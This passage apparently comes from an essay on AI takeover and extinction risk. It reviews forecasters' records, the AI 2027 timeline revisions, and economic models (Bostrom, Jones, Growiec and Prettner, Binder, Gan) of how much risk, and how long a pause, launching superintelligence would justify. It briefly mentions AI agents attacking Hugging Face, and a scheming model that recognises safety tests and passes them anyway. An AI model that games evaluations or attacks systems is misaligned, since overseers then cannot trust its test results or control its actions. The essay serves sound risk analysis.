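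The failure of one story can also make a later one more likely. If no scientific barrier appears and AI becomes alarmingly capable, governments may be more willing to ban it, especially after an accident. Ignoring this would make the estimated risk of catastrophe too high.

### How the forecasters have done

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI milestones, including this one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

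Forecasters looking only a year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly accurate for AI research benchmarks, though participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction.

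In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, an unusually specific scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the project's team expected slower progress on balance.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. For example, the scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and most predictions without numbers were on schedule. An outside check in September 2025, *Checking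 in on AI-2027*, had put the real world only about a month behind the scenario.

The overall grade depends on how the graders combine very different measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. On the measure that matters most for self-improvement, how much AI speeds up AI research, the forecasters' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted.

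Their forecasts of what comes next have changed even more. The table shows when Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, expected various milestones. For most, it gives his median, the date by which he thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that fully automates coding | late 2029 |
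| April 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |

The move to later dates during 2025 was bigger than it looks, because full automation of coding should come before general intelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. In August, the same forecasters made only a small change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and were somewhat more confident.

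Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They all now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

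To its credit, the team has revised its forecasts in both directions, since forecasters who always revise the same way are probably ignoring something. But a 4% surprise within three months suggests that the August model was overconfident. The November forecasts could also reverse, because they rely heavily on METR's report, which has a wide margin of error. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Ege Erdil, who researches AI, gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

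### Why a good record proves little about extinction

A forecaster's record on AI benchmarks helps in judging their estimate of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. The superforecasters' low estimates of risk deserve less weight to the extent that they relied on slow progress. But someone can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about whether AI will try to take over, or whether people could stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate its participants were on short-range questions and how much long-range risk they saw.

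Predictions of human extinction are harder to improve than predictions of AI benchmark results, partly because forecasters can't practice them. A forecaster can make hundreds of predictions about benchmarks, see the results within months and correct any bias. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the predictions.

The absence of a takeover so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of takeover at 10% a year, another puts it near zero, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of being right (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1)). After five such years, the chance would be 37%. If the risk only begins once AI reaches some level of capability, safe years before then are even weaker evidence. Smaller incidents,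 such as the attack on Hugging Face, are more informative, but people who already disagree about AI tend to disagree about what those incidents mean.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The table puts the main estimates next to the questions they answer.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | none | 0.38% |
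| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | no other catastrophe first | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | none | 5% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | none | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | none | 20% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Takeover by misaligned AI | none given | a race at nearly full speed from 2029 | 75% |
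| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | ten years | none given | above 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | none | about 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | three years | companies fail to act | near 50% |

Averaging the last column would not give a meaningful probability, because it would mix a one-year risk with a risk by 2100. The table can still show where people must disagree. If Christiano is right about next year, the chance of a takeover by 2100 is at least 10%. Anyone who accepts both the superforecasters' 0.38% and Samotsvety's 25% must believe that nearly every AI takeover would leave some people alive.

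Only the skeptics and the concerned group answered exactly the same question, and there is no obvious way to average even their estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary mean is about 10%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5%.

More estimates don't necessarily mean more evidence, because the people who make them read one another's work and several belong to the same small circle. Lifland, for example, has been a member of both Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, his team and Christiano were both reacting to the same METR report.

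## How much risk would the gains justify?

Two people can agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to take the risk, because they value the gains and losses differently. Philosophers and economists have built models that measure both on one scale, such as years of life. Each model gives the highest risk at which launching superintelligence would still be worthwhile. Depending on the assumptions, that limit can be anywhere from about one in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

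The simplest models compare launching now with never launching. In practice people could also launch later, when it might be safer, but leaving out that option makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### Years of life

Bostrom counts the years that people alive today can expect to live. Without superintelligence, he puts the average at 40 more years, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he uses his figure of 1,400 years for a world without aging. A launch has some probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, so it raises life expectancy if

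(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and *x* would have to be below one third.

The general formula uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here the event is a person's death. If the hazard rate stays at *m* per year, life expectancy is 1/*m* years. Call the rate *m*₀ without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and *m*₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%), and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching gives people more quality-adjusted years if

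*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%, or from one third to two thirds in the 20-year case.

Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient may sensibly accept a dangerous operation if the disease would soon be fatal without it.

The limit is high because the potential gain is so large, and it stays high even for someone who doubts that the gain will come. Suppose a successful launch has only a 5% chance of ending aging, and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. People who survive the launch can then expect an average of 0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40 = 108 years, and the limit is still 63%. Few people would risk their lives on those terms, which suggests that adding up years misses something about how people value them.

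The formula also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, which would make an even higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But survivors could end up in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit would drop to 1,360/2,800, or 49%.

### Later years and extra years

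Many people care less about what happens to them in the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and a year a century from now counts about 5% as much. In the formula, the discount rate *ρ* simply adds to both hazard rates:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × (*m*₁ + *ρ*)) ÷ (*q*₁ × (*m*₀ + *ρ*))

With *ρ* at 3% and no change in the quality of life, the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

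People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, even though the flip wouldn't change their life expectancy. Drawing on studies in health economics, he assumes that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which would justify a risk of death of up to about 40%, but not the 50% risk of the coin flip.

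The table applies these assumptions to his figures, for a choice between now and never.

| How years count | Limit if people live 1,400 years | Limit if those years are also twice as good | Limit if people live 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 99% | 33% |
| Each extra year counts for less | 93% | 96% | 26% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 72% | 15% |
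| Both | 35% | 61% | 11% |

Discounting makes much more difference than the falling value of extra years. It also makes doubts about whether a successful launch would end aging far more important. If the chance is 5%, discounting at 3% cuts the limit from 63% to about 4%. But a 3% rate implies a lot of impatience, since the hazard rates already account for the risk of dying first. A 30-year-old with this discount rate would value being alive at 76 only a quarter as much as being alive now.

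These choices can determine whether someone would accept the risk of a race. Suppose every AI takeover killed everyone, and a person expected to live 1,400 years after a successful launch. That person would accept the 75% risk Lifland assigns to a race in the top two rows of the table, but refuse it in the bottom two.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with income instead of lifespan. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. In each year that the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* of 10%, about five times the usual US rate, and the AI has a constant chance *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, people consume e^(*gT*) times as much as before, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*).

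Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Another year of AI adds *g* to consumption but puts lives worth *v* at risk with probability *δ*, so it is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

Society should therefore stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* starts at roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

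As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*.

At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. This gives *v* = 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption relative to today's, and *v* reaches 10 when people are e⁴ (about 55) times as rich. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. This gives *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. Society should stop the AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. At *γ* = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

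Jones invented the yearly risk for illustration, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is below *v*'s starting value of 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all under any of the three values of *γ*.

When *γ* is above 1, the good that money can do has a ceiling. At *γ* = 2, an average American today already scores 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would slowly bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. After allowing for this, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of no more than 7.1% for infinite wealth.

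How much risk the gains justify depends on whether AI lengthens lives. In a second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at launch and may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
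| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Lower mortality has such a large effect because a longer life and a risk of death are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". The discounted version of Bostrom's formula gives almost the same result. With a discount rate of 1%, halving a death rate of 1% justifies a risk of 1 − (0.005 + 0.01) ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 25%, even if AI makes nobody any richer. At *γ* = 2 or 3, extra wealth adds only a few percentage points.

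The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to make people much richer but not much longer-lived should accept a risk of only a few percent, unless *γ* is close to 1. The slowness of clinical trials and the uncertainty of curing aging thus matter more to the choice than forecasts of economic growth.

### What a benevolent planner would accept

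In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent social planner who wants whatever is best for people overall, and ask how much risk the planner would tolerate. In their main example, AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people takes over the important decisions, and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. They assume the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a *γ* of 1.5, which they consider realistic.

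This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% at *γ* = 1 and about 0.001% at *γ* = 2. If *γ* is as low as 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because the total value of growing consumption is then infinite.

The 0.28% limit is far below Jones's, even though growth is three times as fast as in his model and *γ* is lower than 2, both of which should raise it. The limit is so low because the planner thinks people are already close to the best life that money can buy. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. At *γ* = 1.5, that puts them within half a percent of the ceiling and makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 years, based on estimates of how much Americans value their lives. Using his figure and leaving everything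 else unchanged would raise the planner's limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so the low limit is due more to the scale on which the planner measures wealth than to anything about AI.

Growiec and Prettner's argument for spending more on safety holds up better, because it works even at *γ* = 1, where there is no ceiling. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, that planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, cutting consumption to an eighth sets people back only about seven years. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and conclude that the world is spending far too little on it.

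### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now. On this view, extinction is terrible because some eight billion people die. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might come to exist, so extinction could be a much greater loss because it also prevents all later generations from living.

Bostrom is better known for the impersonal view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For that to be true, the future must contain at least 10^16 lives.

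Suppose each of those lives lasts 100 years, for a total of 10^18 years. The eight billion people alive today could gain at most about 10^13 years from superintelligence, at 1,360 extra years each. If future generations would do equally well without superintelligence, launching it is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 10^13 ÷ 10^18, or 0.001%. Counting future people alone lowers the limit from 97% to 0.001%.

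However, that calculation assumes that humanity would be safe without superintelligence. If other dangers gave humanity a 10% chance of extinction, and superintelligence would remove them, the limit would be about 10%. If superintelligence would also make the whole future ten times as valuable, perhaps by letting people settle other planets, the limit would be above 90%. So an impersonal view more clearly favors taking as long as necessary to make superintelligence safe than giving it up forever. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view.

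Giving more weight to the future can also raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. Jones finds that if AI only brings wealth, this extra weight pushes the limit toward zero, since an immense future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit can rise to about 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it in two centuries, people born after that would gain nothing from taking the risk, and the limit would fall.

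Discounting is also harder to defend when it applies to other people's lives. A person may be impatient about her own life, but that doesn't make someone born in 2250 less important than someone alive today. Growiec and Prettner's main planner would accept certain human extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only 0.28% of the future's total value.

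### What people want for the world

Someone can reject the impersonal view and still care about the future, because people who exist now want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom notes that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one to save her. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Häggström objects that this still includes only people who are already alive. He cares about future generations, so a calculation of what is good for existing people should include that preference. He also doubts that most people want anything like this deal. He thinks most would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. An advocate of a quick launch could answer that people are confused about what they really want, but overruling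 them on those grounds would be extreme paternalism.

A thought experiment supports part of this objection. If everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end of their natural lives, most people would surely consider it a disaster. It wouldn't be one if only the well-being of existing people mattered.

The stronger such a preference is, the more it lowers the limit. Suppose people value humanity's survival as much as the 40 years they expect to live. Never launching is then worth 80 years to each of them and a successful launch is worth 1,440, so the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. With discounting at 3%, valuing humanity's survival as much as the rest of one's life lowers the limit from 44% to 28%. To bring the undiscounted limit down to 1%, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as roughly 135,000 years of their own lives. Some parents might say they do, but many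 people would find it hard to value humanity's survival in years of their own lives at all.

In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has replied that governments do much more for present citizens than for people in the distant future. That is true, but it shows only that people give the future less weight, not that they give it none.

Bostrom has also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. It may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it helps to study each part separately. When introducing the paper, he warns that it leaves out important factors. He had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

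Häggström finds this infuriating. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that AI companies should hurry, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a catastrophe could come before the rest of the work is ready. Studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle says that it concerns existing people. But a reader who remembers only the 97% will greatly overestimate the support for taking such a risk.

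### Consent and unequal stakes

A surgeon can ask a patient for consent, but nobody can ask eight billion people, and those who refuse would face the risk along with everyone else. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Bostrom has answered that a patient also needs to know the odds, and that calculating them is useful no matter who decides. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking people first.

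An average can also hide how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. A technology that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. It would be worth launching under the formula, though almost everyone would call it mass murder. Jones acknowledges a related problem, that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would justify a lower limit on risk than his.

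Bostrom expects that the best launch date would be earlier for the old, the sick and the poor than for people who are young and comfortable, because the first group has less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. The case for launching early is stronger if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

Jones's first model illustrates how large such differences could be. If *γ* is 2 and the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, an average American should not run the AI at all. Under the same assumptions, someone who consumes half as much has a *v* of only 2.5, and running the AI is worthwhile for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Both would face the same risk, so one of them would have to accept the other's choice. Running the AI is worthwhile for the poorer person only if they receive a share of the growth, which the model assumes.

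One moral view would favor the young instead, because it holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that years beyond a full life add little. On this view the old have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom thinks the view seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

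The decision may not be up to any of these people. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make it. They think the public lives of such leaders suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk, and that competition may push them to gamble even if they would rather not.

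## When is it worth waiting?

Launching superintelligence later, when it may be safer, is a third option besides launching it now or never. A patient who would accept a 50% risk of dying in surgery today should still wait if a much better surgeon arrives next month. But people also die while they wait, so the answer depends on how much safer each month of delay would make the launch.

### Binder's condition

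Bostrom cites a very simple model of this trade-off, which Damon Binder published in 2021. It compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the background danger of going without it. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background hazard rate. Before then, waiting improves safety more than the added exposure to background danger reduces it.

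A version with constant rates shows how this works. Let *p* be the risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety research makes it fall at a rate *d* per year. Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a rate *m*. The chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch after *t* years is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting slightly longer shrinks the left-hand factor at the rate *m* and makes the right-hand factor grow at the rate *d* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). These rates are equal when

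*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *d*)

People should therefore wait until the risk falls to this level, or launch immediately if it is already lower. The table uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year (*m* = 0.025) and a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate of safety progress, *d* | Best risk at launch | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | none | 50% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
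| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years | 90% |

At *d* = 0.02, safety research is too slow to be worth waiting for. A year of research raises the chance of success by only 2% of its value, while 2.5% of people die. At *d* = 1, the risk falls by 63% a year, so a three-year wait is enough. The longest wait, about nine years, occurs at *d* of roughly 0.08, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but takes years to reduce the risk sufficiently.

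This version ignores the value of life before launch. It counts only whether people reach a successful launch, as if the years until then were worth nothing. Bostrom's own formula includes those years. If *m*₀ is the death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one and *ρ* the discount rate, the best risk at launch is

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *d*)

The next table applies it to the same three cases.

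| *d* | Wait if success brings 1,400 years | The same, with later years discounted at 3% | Wait if success brings 60 years, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 22 years | 50 years |
| 0.2 | 7.7 years | 8.3 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |

Leaving out the years before launch hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years of life, because they are such a small part of the total. But if success brings only 60 years, it matters a great deal. An immediate launch at 50% risk would then give people 30 years on average, ten fewer than they would have without superintelligence. Discounting at 3% a year has a similar effect in the top row, because the highest risk worth taking for an immediate launch is then 44%, which is below the starting risk.

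Discounting can also shorten the wait. If life after launch were far better than life today, an impatient person would want to reach it sooner, and a 3% discount rate would cut the wait at *d* = 0.2 from 7.5 years to about four.

The calculations so far use the rate at which individuals die. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should use the background rate of extinction, which is much lower. If that rate were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best wait under the simple formula would be 23 years at *d* = 0.2, when the risk would be down to 0.5%. At *d* = 0.02, it would be 118 years instead of zero. So people who agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research can still disagree by a century about when to launch.

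### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably progress faster at some times than at others. Until a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers use up the easy improvements.

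He calls the time before such a system exists Phase 1, and any deliberate pause between its completion and its launch Phase 2. He divides the pause into four stages. Progress is very fast for weeks or months (2a), fast for about another year (2b), about as slow as in Phase 1 for several years (2c), and very slow after that (2d).

For each stage, the table shows an invented rate of progress and the risk below which further waiting is no longer worthwhile, according to Binder's condition.

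| Stage | Length | *d* | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 2 | 1.2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 0.7 | 3.4% |
| 2c | several years | 0.1 | 20% |
| 2d | no end | 0.01 | 71% |

Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. It falls to 12% during stage 2a and to 6% during 2b. In 2c any risk below 20% is low enough to launch, so the best pause lasts 15 months. If the risk starts at 80%, it is still 24% after 15 months, and the pause should continue for nearly two more years. These results are typical of Bostrom's, in which the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

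The same reasoning can favor hurrying through Phase 1. In the example with a starting risk of 20%, if developers finish the system a year early, they lose a year of slow safety progress at *d* = 0.1. This raises the risk after the 15-month pause from 6% to 6.7%, but people avoid a year in which 2.5% of them would have died. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers move quickly until the system exists and are then prepared to slow down before launching it.

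The strategy depends on developers stopping. If they hurry and then launch without a pause, the risk in the example is 22%. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use its lead to pause, but that leads now last only a few months. The windfall is also his guess about how research will go. If it never comes, hurrying through Phase 1 gains much less.

A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that people may then conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A pause may also never end, because the people in charge always have a reason to wait a little longer. If leaders are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to its successors.

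The best length of the pause depends on the death rate. Nearly superintelligent AI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, which would favor a shorter pause. A treatment for aging would favor a longer one. Bostrom calculates that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten.

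### Letting tests decide

In the models so far, people know the risk at every moment. In another of Bostrom's models, they know only that it started at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they consider each value equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of the time.

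Before any test, the estimated risk is 50%, the average of the seven values. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to 20% and a second lowers it to 12%. A failure on the first test raises it from 50% to 80%. The tests are good at exposing very risky systems but poor at distinguishing between moderately risky ones, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

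With tests like these, people can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than choosing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's calculations, the tests always help, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. Under the best policy, people usually launch the system within a year or two unless it turns out to be very risky.

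The result depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. A scheming model that recognized the test might pass every time, and its passes would then provide no information. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's timing models put the danger of misaligned AI at a single moment, the launch. Recursive self-improvement may have no such moment, because a company could train a long series of models. Each might do harm while the company is still testing it or using it for research, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

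In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with time spent in some condition, such as having a dangerous model in use. Step risk comes from each move to a new condition, such as training a stronger model whose behavior nobody yet knows. For mountain climbers, the cold near the summit is a state risk because they are exposed to it for as long as they stay there. A fall on a difficult stretch is a step risk because they face it once, however long they rest beforehand.

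Slowing down can therefore make AI development more dangerous. Suppose a company makes ten advances that each add 0.02 to the total hazard (the step risk), and its models add another 0.01 for every month they exist (the state risk). A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). If the advances take a year, the total is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, and the probability of catastrophe is 27%. If they take two years, the step risk is still 0.20, but the state risk doubles to 0.24. The total is then 0.44, and the probability rises to 36%.

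A slower pace helps if people use the time to make the models safer. If the extra year of safety research halves both kinds of risk, the total hazard of the two-year path falls to 0.22, which means a 20% chance of catastrophe. The example assumes that hasty advances are no more dangerous than careful ones. If they are more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to test each model, slowing down could also reduce step risk directly.

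### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

The most detailed model of this problem comes from the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It follows an AI company from when AI fully automates coding to when AI beats top experts at virtually everything. The company's compute doubles every six months. In the main scenario, 45% of the compute serves customers, 50% goes to research that makes AI more capable, and 5% goes to safety research.

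Capability research speeds up as compute grows and as the AI gets better at research. With the same compute, the final AI does research ten times as fast as the first. Getting from the first AI to the final one takes 18 months at full speed, but the upper half of the capability gain, and about three-quarters of the danger, come in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against every later model. At any moment,

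monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. When the company spends the usual 5% of its compute on safety research, a month of that research lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. Moving all its compute to safety makes the company learn only 2.74 times as fast, partly because half of the usual learning comes from work that needs no extra compute, such as studying models already in use.

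A version of Binder's condition shows whether to pause for a month:

benefit of the month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, pausing for a month at the usual level of safety research adds 0.086 to *S*. The hazard still ahead is 1.386 and the hazard of standing still is 0.002, so the pause removes about 0.117 of hazard on net. From around month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the climb remains to be made safer. This calculation assumes that after the pause the company continues along the path it would have taken anyway.

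Gan then imagines a regulator that wants to make two promises. The first is to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of 0.0492, a little under a 5% chance of catastrophe per month. At full speed, the company breaks this ceiling in month 13, and by the end the hazard is 1.2 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed that high. The second promise is a deadline. The company must reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about a year.

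The regulator has to commit to a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan shows that it can't keep both promises if the research is too weak:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must halve it 5.8 times.
2. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company does nothing but safety research. All of them together take 17.2 months.
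3. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it needs at full speed and the 12 the deadline allows.
4. If safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take more than 30 months.

The company can't avoid this limit by rescheduling the work, because it needs the knowledge whatever the order. The limit means that a month of ordinary safety research must remove at least about 4.8% of all later danger. Even that may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the AI.

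### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research for a year and not advance its AI at all. It would then follow its original 18-month path exactly, one year late.

This works because the company's compute has quadrupled by the time it starts. The original path needed half of the company's compute, but a year later the same path needs only an eighth. If the company uses the other seven-eighths for safety research, it learns almost as fast while developing the AI as it did during the year of waiting.

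The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, which means that a month of ordinary research removes at least 5.8% of later danger. Gan's "productivity bound" is the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out. The plan can guarantee both promises if this bound is at least 0.69, and no rule can if it is below 0.57. If the bound falls between those figures, nobody knows whether some other rule would work.

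| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of learning, then replay with all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

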